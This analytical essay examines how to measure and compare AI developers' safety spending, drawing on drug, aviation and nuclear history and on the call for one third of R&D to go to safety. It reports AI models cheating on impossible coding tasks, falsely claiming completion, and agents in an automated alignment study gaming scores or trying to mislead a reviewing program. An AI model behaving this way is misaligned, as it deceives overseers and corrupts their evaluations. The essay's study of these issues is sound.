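A generous count of safety spending can include work that mainly makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave dozens of language models a general capability score, based on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how closely it correlated with their results on tests that researchers had presented as measures of safety. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models did better. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such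 a test, and announce progress on safety that it would have made anyway. On other tests, including one for knowledge useful in making weapons, the more capable models looked more dangerous.

The study is a good reason to distrust a safety label that rests only on a test score. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because it compared models and did not examine spending. A correlation across models also can't show that a particular safety project sped up capability work. Some research might raise a safety score for reasons unrelated to the model's general ability, even on a test where the two usually rise together.

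*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. It argues that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not capture the answer, and it proposes new measurements. Anthropic's rule, introduced six months later, is a bookkeeping convention. If the company applies it consistently, its figures can be compared from week to week, but the rule can't establish how much a given project contributed to capabilities or safety.

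### Counting safety staff

A headcount avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can usually tell what a person works on more easily than what a computer is used for. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked leading developers for figures on their safety staff. When they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, or at most 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

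Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety. According to Olson's March 2026 column, as carried by Mint, the work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from pushing users into psychosis. Glass.ai also included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff" who might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, so they could raise the numerator without belonging in the denominator.

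Other errors make the count too low. Many engineers don't describe their work on LinkedIn, and those who work on secret projects have good reason not to. Olson acknowledges that the search probably missed relevant staff. If it missed half of them, the true number would be 746 and the share about 6.8%. The share would reach 10% only if the search had missed two out of every three.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimate was too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

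Anthropic's reply is plausible. Suppose a developer has 100 full-time safety staff and another 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. A search for safety jobs will find 100 people, but the company is paying for the equivalent of 200. But the companies again declined to give figures, and a company could say "safety is everyone's job" whether its engineers spend a tenth of their time on it or none. The companies either have these figures or could get them from an inexpensive survey of how staff use their time, so the uncertainty should count against them more than against Glass.ai.

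The 3.4% is also a share of all 11,000 employees, who presumably include lawyers, salespeople and accountants. If half of them worked in research and engineering, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of that group. Comparing the 3.4% with Anthropic's 6% doesn't show that safety staff get more than their share of chips, because the first figure covers all employees at four companies, while the second covers only one company's research compute.

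A low headcount also doesn't prove that a team is too small, because a few people can do important work. Olson mentions that one person was the main author of the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, and she presents this as a sign of how little Anthropic invests. But she also writes that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. A low headcount is better evidence of understaffing when the work needs many people, such as testing each new model for dozens of dangerous abilities before its release date.

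### One set of accounts, several safety shares

To combine compute and staff in one ratio, we need a common unit, and money is the obvious one. Financial filings may help with the denominator. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, mentions that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An S-1 normally gives total spending on research and development, but a company does not have to list safety spending separately.

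A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the safety share depends on the remaining choices. It spends $20 billion a year: $8 billion on serving customers, $9 billion on R&D compute, $2 billion on R&D staff and $1 billion on other staff. Safety work accounts for $0.54 billion of the R&D compute spending and $0.2 billion of the R&D staff spending, a total of $0.74 billion. Another $1.35 billion of the R&D compute spending goes to dual-use work.

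| Safety spending counted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute and staff ($0.74bn) | All spending ($20bn) | 3.7% |
| Safety compute ($0.54bn) | R&D compute ($9bn) | 6.0% |
| Safety compute and staff ($0.74bn) | All R&D ($11bn) | 6.7% |
| Safety staff ($0.2bn) | R&D staff ($2bn) | 10.0% |
| Safety compute and staff, plus dual-use compute ($2.09bn) | All spending ($20bn) | 10.5% |
| Safety compute and staff, plus dual-use compute ($2.09bn) | All R&D ($11bn) | 19.0% |

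For this developer, counting dual-use compute as safety spending makes the biggest difference, raising the safety share of R&D from 6.7% to 19%. The increase is large because dual-use work, at only 15% of R&D compute, is still much larger than the other safety work. Adding staff salaries to the compute figure raises the share only from 6.0% to 6.7%.

The drug figures are shares of research and development spending, so the last row should be compared with the generous drug count, in which all trials make up 57–92%. On that basis, the developer's safety share is at most a third of the drug industry's. On a strict count, the developer spends 6.7% on safety, within the drug industry's range of 4–33%. Comparing the developer's strict 6.7% with the generous 57–92% would make the drug industry's share look at least eight times as large. The developer is invented, so these figures don't show how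 any real company compares, but a critic using a real company's accounts would also have to choose which counts to compare.

Now suppose the developer doubles its safety spending to $1.48 billion while its compute costs quadruple. R&D compute rises to $36 billion and serving customers to $32 billion. Staff costs stay at $3 billion because the company fills its new safety jobs by moving researchers from other teams. Safety's share falls from 6.7% to 3.9% of R&D spending and from 3.7% to 2.1% of all spending. To keep safety at 6.7% of R&D spending, the company would have to spend about $2.56 billion on it, nearly three and a half times its original safety spending.

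That decline is bad news if the extra compute produces models with new and dangerous abilities, because safety teams with twice the money may then face four or five times as many problems. It matters much less if the company spends the extra compute on larger versions of familiar experiments. The share is 3.9% in both cases, so one would have to look at the models to tell the two cases apart.

The safety share can also rise without any new safety work. If the original developer cancels a training run and cuts its R&D compute from $9 billion to $6 billion, safety goes from 6.7% of R&D to 9.3%. Cancelling the run might well make the world safer by giving researchers more time, but the safety teams have no more money than before. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to shift if AI developers coordinated to slow down.

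Automation causes a subtler distortion. Chan and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the capital share of AI research spending, which is the part spent on things like compute rather than people. It is 82% for the invented developer. Suppose its safety teams replace $0.1 billion of staff with agents that do the same work for $0.02 billion of compute. Safety rises from 6.0% to 6.2% of R&D compute, but falls from 6.7% to 6.0% of all R&D spending. As agents take over more research, a developer that publishes only its compute share could report steady improvement just because it was replacing safety researchers faster than other staff.

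### Safety work that others pay for

Deployers are organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or operations, such as a hospital that uses one to decide which patients need a doctor first. The hospital may pay to test the model on its own records, train nurses to question the model's advice and log the model's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight and monitor how the systems perform. Government institutes also test models with public money.

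Adding this spending can raise or lower the share, depending on what goes into the total. Suppose the invented developer's customers spend $0.5 billion a year on checking its models and government institutes spend $0.05 billion. Safety spending rises to $1.29 billion, and if the total grows by the same $0.55 billion, the share of all spending rises from 3.7% to 6.3%. But customers also spend money to fit the models into their businesses. If that costs $10 billion and is also included in the total, the share is 4.2%. The total should exclude the fees customers pay the developer, because that money is already counted when the developer spends it.

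It makes more sense to exclude outside spending when judging whether a developer does enough. The developer doesn't control that spending and can't take credit for a hospital's caution. Including it would also reward bad work, because a less reliable model would require customers to check more of its answers, which would raise the combined safety share.

An assessment of whether a country spends enough on AI safety should include spending outside AI developers, since some risks appear only where people use the model. For example, a hospital using a model knows that many of its patients are elderly and take several drugs at once, but the developer doesn't. Still, no amount of hospital testing can replace research on whether a model will deceive its operators, which usually requires access to the model's internals and training. A combined figure would be more useful if it listed the two kinds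 of work separately.

Some safety work involves both a developer and an outside organization. If the developer pays an outside group to test a model, the cost belongs to the developer and should be counted only once. If a government institute does the testing, its salaries count as public spending. The developer's spending then includes the hours its engineers spend helping the institute and the cost of fixing the flaws the institute finds. Those fixes could easily cost more than the test.

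## Spending to meet known standards and spending on unsolved research

A company can calculate the cost of assurance work in advance, but not the cost of safety research. The main objection to using another industry's safety share as a benchmark for AI developers rests on this difference. A drug company's safety share is what it spends to meet an existing standard, and much of AI safety has no such standard.

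### From a requirement to a budget

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a new pill causes liver failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. By the usual rule of thumb, the company has to treat about 3,000 patients without a case. At $40,000 per patient, the trial costs $120 million. If the company spends another $280 million finding the drug and learning to manufacture it, the trial accounts for 30% of the $400 million total.

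The 30% share results from the regulator's limit and the company's other costs, and nobody chose it. If the regulator tightened the limit to 1 in 2,000, the company would need 6,000 patients and $240 million, and the share would rise to 46%. If finding the drug had instead cost $100 million less, the share would be 40%, and patients would be no safer.

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether a new model will deceive its operators once it has a chance to do serious damage. A regulator could easily write down a limit for this risk. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to show that their risks are below limits set by regulators, and gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for AI systems escaping human control.

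The next step, testing, is the difficult one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer can't safely put a model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models trained to misbehave, and probes for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. There is no agreed way to get from the results to a probability of 1 in 100,000.

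It is also hard to know how much a combination of tests reduces risk. Suppose a developer runs three tests, and each misses a deceptive model one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only one time in 1,000. If they all fail because the model can tell when it is being tested, all three will miss it one time in ten. The tests cost the same in both cases, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of 100. Even if the developer paid for thirty tests, it might still not know how much they reduced the risk.

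The objection applies to only some AI safety work. A developer can measure how many known attacks a misuse classifier blocks and get a quote for better locks on its data centres. Much of that work looks like ordinary assurance, so it is reasonable to compare it with work in other industries. The comparison is weakest for alignment, which is also the area of AI safety that worries many critics most.

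### Whether an unsolved problem calls for more money

One reply is that the drug industry's share should be a minimum for AI, because an AI developer has to pay to find a method as well as to carry out the eventual checks.

AI developers can pay for safety research now, but they can't pay for checks that don't exist yet. Suppose a proven test for deception would cost $500 million a year to run. If researchers could make good use of $2 billion a year to develop that test, the developer should spend more today than it will once the problem is solved. If they could use only $200 million, it should spend less. Which case applies depends on the marginal return, meaning how much risk the next dollar of research removes, and the drug industry's accounts contain no information about that.

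Spending money is also only one way to deal with an unknown risk. If engineers don't know whether a bridge can carry lorries, the city can ban lorries while they find out. The ban may be very expensive for hauliers, but it adds nothing to the city's safety budget. An AI developer can likewise delay a model or restrict what it may do.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes this reasoning to its limit, arguing that nobody can safely build superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, however careful they are. This implies that no safety share would be large enough. The book contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability was above 3 in 1,000,000, and his colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate it. AI researchers have no equivalent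 calculation. Even someone who doubts that the situation is this hopeless can accept that the lack of a method is an argument for caution in general, including a bigger research budget.

The reply does show that a developer can't defend a small safety budget by saying that no standard requires a larger one. If good research is going unfunded, that is a failing regardless of how much drug companies spend on safety.

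### The Comet and metal fatigue

Another reply is that the older industries also began with unsolved problems, which is true. The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a useful example because its maker took testing seriously.

De Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946. To be profitable, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, so the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air would be about 50% greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court of inquiry into two Comet crashes, British rules required a cabin designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested sections of it to twice that working pressure.

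The unanswered question was how long such a cabin would last. The metal stretches slightly each time the cabin is pressurised, and repeated stretching can start a crack. Engineers already knew about this process, called fatigue, and Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* treats the idea that they didn't as a popular myth. But De Havilland, other experts and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the technical requirements, wrongly believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

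The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. A year later, one broke up near Calcutta, killing 43 people. The Indian inquiry attributed the accident to a violent storm, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. On 10 January 1954, another Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board, and the airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets. De Havilland's engineers still didn't know the cause, but This Day in Aviation reports that they recommended more than 60 modifications. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, and BOAC grounded the fleet again.

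The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. Its engineers concluded that a Comet cabin could fail after about 1,000 pressurisations. The aircraft lost near Elba had been through 1,290.

The court reported in February 1955, less than ten months after the last crash. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run repeated pressure tests on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. This condition addressed a flaw in de Havilland's own fatigue tests. The company had used a section of cabin that it had previously overloaded, which had probably made the metal more resistant to cracking.

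According to MiGFlug's *The de Havilland Comet*, the redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958, so a safe version arrived about four years after the last crash. Learning about fatigue took much longer. FAA slides from 2011 link later changes to American rules to accidents in 1977 and 1988.

De Havilland carried out the original tests, backed by an advance order from the government and BOAC. Taxpayers paid for the laboratory that found the cause. A safety spending ratio for de Havilland in 1952 might have looked quite good, since the company was exceeding the official requirements. Doubling its budget for the same kind of test would have achieved little, because the company did not realize that a strong cabin could still wear out quickly. The test that exposed the problem needed a tank of water and a spare aircraft, both of which were probably available before passenger service began.

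### The dispute over emergency core cooling

American nuclear engineers also faced an unsolved problem in the 1960s. Most of what follows comes from the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over regulation in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water is lost. An emergency core cooling system is supposed to pump in water before that happens. Experts were confident that the containment building in older, smaller plants would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. They lost that confidence as reactors grew larger. In October 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force acknowledged that molten fuel could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public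 safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, and engineers had very little experimental experience with it.

The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to study this kind of accident. The project fell badly behind schedule because of weak management, a change in design and a lack of money. Despite complaints from its own regulatory staff, the AEC diverted funds from the project and from other safety research to fast breeder reactors, a new type intended to produce more fuel than it consumed.

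In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments with an electrically heated core only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to show that real systems would fail, but nobody had expected the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations engineers relied on for real reactors.

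The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants might have to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and critics demanded the shutdown of the 11 plants then operating. Scientists at government laboratories shared some of these doubts. Daniel Ford, who testified for the group, said he was astonished by how many insiders disagreed with the AEC's official position, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019).

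Public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and the AEC issued new requirements that December, seven years after setting up the task force. The plants kept running in the meantime. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) summarises a case in which campaigners asked the AEC to close twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision.

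Much of the research was publicly funded. The AEC had sponsored hundreds of small experiments since the early 1950s. According to *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018), the AEC also paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency cooling systems.

A safety spending ratio for the AEC would have been informative, even though nobody could have said what percentage of its reactor research budget was enough to solve the cooling problem. A falling percentage would have shown that the AEC was moving money away from the problem while the plants that depended on a solution were getting larger. Safety shares can therefore reveal an organisation's priorities even when nobody knows how much spending an unsolved research problem requires.

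The interim criteria also show how a regulator can reduce risk before the research is finished, by limiting a plant's power. A 1,000-megawatt plant restricted to 95% of its power loses 50 megawatts of output. Its owner pays for that safety margin in lost sales, which no safety budget includes.

### Comparing industries at the same stage

The two cases support the claim that older industries once had unsolved problems, but they undermine the usual benchmark. An aircraft maker that tests a cabin for fatigue today is paying to repeat a method that others worked out after people had died. An AI developer looking for a way to detect deception is in a position closer to that of the engineers who didn't yet know they needed the tank to test for fatigue.

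The safety share of spending can vary greatly with the stage at which it is measured. Suppose a manufacturer in the 1950s spends £10 million developing an airliner, including £1 million on structural tests. The aircraft breaks up, and a government laboratory spends £2 million finding out why. Ten years later, the manufacturer develops another airliner for £10 million, including £500,000 for tests by the now established method. The manufacturer's safety share fell from 10% to 5%, even though the second aircraft was safer. Including the laboratory's work raises the first project's share to 25% (£3 million of £12 million). Someone could quote any of these figures as the aviation industry's safety share.

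A fair comparison with AI would therefore use the years between an industry's first commercial product and its first accepted method of controlling its main hazard. It would count government and university research for both AI and the older industry, and separate the search for new methods from routine testing. For nuclear power, the relevant figures would come from the AEC's budgets in the 1960s, and for aviation, from the accounts of de Havilland and the Royal Aircraft Establishment. Critics of AI companies quote present-day figures instead, probably because they are much easier to find.

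AI today is more like nuclear power in 1971 than the Comet in 1946. Many people already use the products, and researchers have seen worrying results in small tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Like the Idaho experiments, these tests used artificial conditions, and people can reasonably disagree about what the results imply for real use.

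Even a comparison at the same stage would have a serious limitation. The Comet investigators had wreckage, a cause they could reproduce in a tank, and years to redesign the aircraft. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, since a developer that is wrongly confident in a very capable model may deploy it before anyone notices the error. If they are right, AI developers have to solve more of the problem in advance than de Havilland did, and what aviation spent when it could learn from crashes may be too low a benchmark. The historical figures would be more useful if AI failures stayed small and visible.

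### Safety engineering that already applies

Some critics reject the premise that AI safety is mostly unsolved. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that engineers already know how to assess dangerous systems and that AI companies have replaced those engineering methods with weaker ones under the same names. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, and their paper deals mainly with military uses of AI.

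They want society to decide first how much risk it will accept, through elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers then identify how a particular system could cause harm and build a safety case to show that the risk stays below the limit. On this view, a company that sets its own limit and judges itself against it is making a decision that belongs to society.

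When an AI model has a well-defined use, it is possible to estimate the cost of showing that it meets a safety requirement. Engineers often rate safety systems on a four-level scale. At level 3, a system may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. For example, a chemical plant might want a model to decide when to shut down an overheating pump. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets level 3, the plant needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Level 4 requires about 30,000. If each trial costs $10, the additional trials for level 4 cost $270,000.

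Engineers can also make a system safe without trusting every part of it. If an AI model controls a plant, the operators could fit a mechanical valve that opens at a set temperature regardless of the model's output. They would then have much less need to know whether the model was aligned. This approach suits any developer or customer who can specify exactly where a model will operate and what it can affect.

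Safety is much harder to assess for a general-purpose agent that writes software and uses the internet on behalf of millions of people. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions it will operate in, and trials don't give reliable statistics if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that no one can assess the safety of a model in the abstract. They conclude that assessors should examine each use separately, and that many military uses would fail. That is a reason to refuse some uses, but it doesn't imply any particular level of research spending.

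They also regard extinction risks as speculative and distinguish alignment, which they say is about what a system is meant to do, from the hazards the system creates. The unsolved part of AI safety looks smaller partly because they classify some of it under other headings. Hazard analysis only partly addresses the concern that models might deceive their operators.

Nuclear safety standards also developed more slowly than the method suggests. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a later AI Now report, explain that Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the first study to estimate the probabilities of severe accidents came out only in 1975. It overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Plants had been operating for many years by then. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves write that agreeing on acceptable risk can take years or decades.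 So established safety engineering can supply a standard for some AI systems now, but for others a standard has yet to be worked out, as was the case in nuclear power well after plants began selling electricity.

### Researchers, compute and ideas

An AI developer that doubles its alignment budget in response to the criticism may or may not get twice as much useful research, depending on what was limiting the research.

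Experienced researchers may be the scarcest input. If a company pays 100 of them $600,000 each and can't find any more this year, it could double the $60 million bill by doubling their salaries. That would sharply raise its safety share without changing the research. Higher pay should attract people from other fields over several years, but the original 100 will need to supervise them while they learn.

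More compute helps only if researchers have more experiments ready to run. If each researcher can design and interpret four experiments at a time, a team of 100 can handle 400. If the company has enough chips for 300, a one-third increase in compute would be very valuable. Any more would sit idle until the company hired more people or found ways to automate their work.

Ideas are the hardest input to buy. De Havilland could run many tests on the Comet but lacked the right idea, while the AEC's researchers in Idaho knew which experiment they wanted to run but lacked money and good management. Alignment research probably includes problems of both kinds. More money would help quickly where researchers already know what experiment to run, but only slowly and unpredictably where they still need the right idea.

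Extra money can also pay for more work in the wrong direction. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks that people judge badly, and they point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. A larger physics budget in 1870 might well have paid for more research on the aether.

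A developer could publish a list of the safety experiments that its researchers proposed last year and that it turned down for lack of chips or staff. This would be better evidence of whether its safety research is underfunded than the share of its spending that goes to safety. A long list of good proposals would be strong evidence of underfunding, whatever that share was. If the list were empty, that would suggest something other than chips or staff was limiting the research, unless researchers had stopped asking.

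### What automated researchers can do

AI agents could relieve the shortage of researchers. The clearest evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley. It tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

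For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. The rules barred them from using the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The program also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

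On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one test and 8% on another, the ordinary average is 29% but the geometric mean is only 20%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

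The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often far from complete. In two follow-up experiments on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no detectable advantage over letting them choose their own.

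The agents had advantages over the researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't present the contest as equal. The agents could learn from each result, while the researchers never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' score for each fault was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas, and the highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

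An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training and the work of building the system.

In a more ambitious experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the agents had been optimising for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

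The study doesn't show that agents can do alignment research in general. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and they say the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to check. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents had a score to improve, but nobody has a trustworthy score for whether a very capable model would betray its operators when it mattered. When the agents trained against a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests a poor measure could easily mislead them.

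A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. None of the winning methods came from cheating that the monitor detected. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest errors. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to spot.

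Cheap agents could therefore make checking research, rather than doing it, the bottleneck. If a person spent two hours reviewing each of the 1,601 methods, the work would take about 3,200 hours and cost $480,000 at the study's rate of pay. Chen and colleagues use automated monitors to avoid most of this work, but someone must then establish that the monitors are reliable.

Harder problems would also need much more compute. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a 30-minute experiment can't detect them. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need about 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect that this may make alignment progress more slowly than capability. A developer facing such problems could put far more compute into safety than it does now, if somebody had first worked out what to measure.

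## The call for one third of AI research and development

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It proposed this minimum although nobody knows how much useful safety research a bigger budget would buy. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and their 22 co-authors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with the same figure.

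Several versions of the request are now in circulation. They sound alike, but they would cost a developer very different amounts.

### How the wording changed

Chinese and Western scientists made a similar call in the same month, after meeting near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement is reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They called on leading developers to make a "minimum spending commitment" to AI safety of a third of their AI research and development, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Six of the 19 signatories, including Bengio and Russell, also co-wrote the paper, so the two calls are not independent evidence that a third is the right share.

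The joint statement drops "ethical use" and calls for spending on "AI safety". Its Chinese text is narrower still, calling for a third to go to AI safety *research*. A developer could count the cost of running its misuse classifiers towards the English target, but hardly towards the Chinese one.

Hinton did not sign the statement, and his own later calls were for computing power instead of money. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he wants companies to use 20–30% of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control. That December, he told the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that the law should make developers give a third of their computing power to safety research, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton*. He repeated the figure in a television interview, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey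 Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* describes and Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025) dates to late April 2025. There he said "like a third", and PPC Land quotes him asking for "a significant fraction like a third", so he seems to mean a rough share.

The publisher of *Science* loosened the wording further in its press release, asking for "at least one-third of their budgets" without limiting this to AI research and development. Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* carries the release.

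The hypothetical developer used earlier to compare safety shares illustrates how much these changes matter. It spends $20 billion a year, including $11 billion on research and development ($9 billion of that on compute) and $8 billion on compute for customers. On a strict count, it spends $0.74 billion on safety.

| Version | Share | Of what | For what | Cost to the invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
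| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 and May 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budget | Safety and ethical use | $3.7bn |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, October 2023 | At least a third | AI research and development | AI safety (Chinese text: AI safety research) | $3.7bn |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 20–30% | Computing resources | Studying how AI might evade human control | $3.4–5.1bn |
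| Hinton, December 2024 and April 2025 | A third | Computing power | Safety research | $5.7bn |
| Press release for the *Science* paper, May 2024 | At least a third | Budgets | Assessing and mitigating risks | $6.7bn |

The Hinton rows are based on the assumption that he means all of a company's compute, including the part that serves customers. If he means only the compute used for research, a third costs $3 billion. A developer that gave a third of all its compute to safety, and took it entirely from research, would use 63% of its research compute for safety and have to cut its other research by about 60%.

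### Where the figure comes from

Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the one-third figure. They describe the risks, list five kinds of research problem, and then make their request "given the stakes". The problems are overseeing models that can exploit weaknesses in the oversight, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work inside, detecting dangerous abilities early, and preparing for failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory, such as a model that feigns obedience. They cite *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (2021), a list of open research problems, alongside the request. Such a list is good evidence that a lot of work remains, but a company can't use it to estimate the cost of that work, let alone the fraction of its budget needed.

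Bengio and colleagues name pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as areas where governments already reduce risk through oversight, not to justify a budget share for safety. The *Science* version adds references on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. These references come from Europe's air traffic organisation, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on infusion pumps, and Britain's Ministry of Defence, and none of them supports a budget share either.

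A critic who quotes the drug industry's 50–90% figure together with the call for one third is combining two arguments that the researchers kept separate. The case for one third would be no weaker if the true drug figure were 5%.

The *Science* version measures current effort only by publications, 1–3% of which are about safety, and a count of papers is a poor guide to spending. Hinton's estimate is also rough. He told the Yomiuri that the current level was about 1% and that investment had to rise thirtyfold, which is the increase from 1% to about a third. From the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026, the increase to a third would be less than sixfold.

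### Comparable to capability funding

Bengio and colleagues describe one third of the AI research and development budget as "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities. But a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capabilities spends twice as much on capabilities, and most people wouldn't call those amounts comparable.

The phrase can be read in at least two ways. The request is for *at least* a third, so a third may be the floor and equality the aim. Equality would take half the budget, which for the invented developer is $5.5 billion instead of $3.7 billion. Or "comparable" may mean only the same order of magnitude, which would be a natural use of the word for people who believed the ratio was currently one to thirty or worse.

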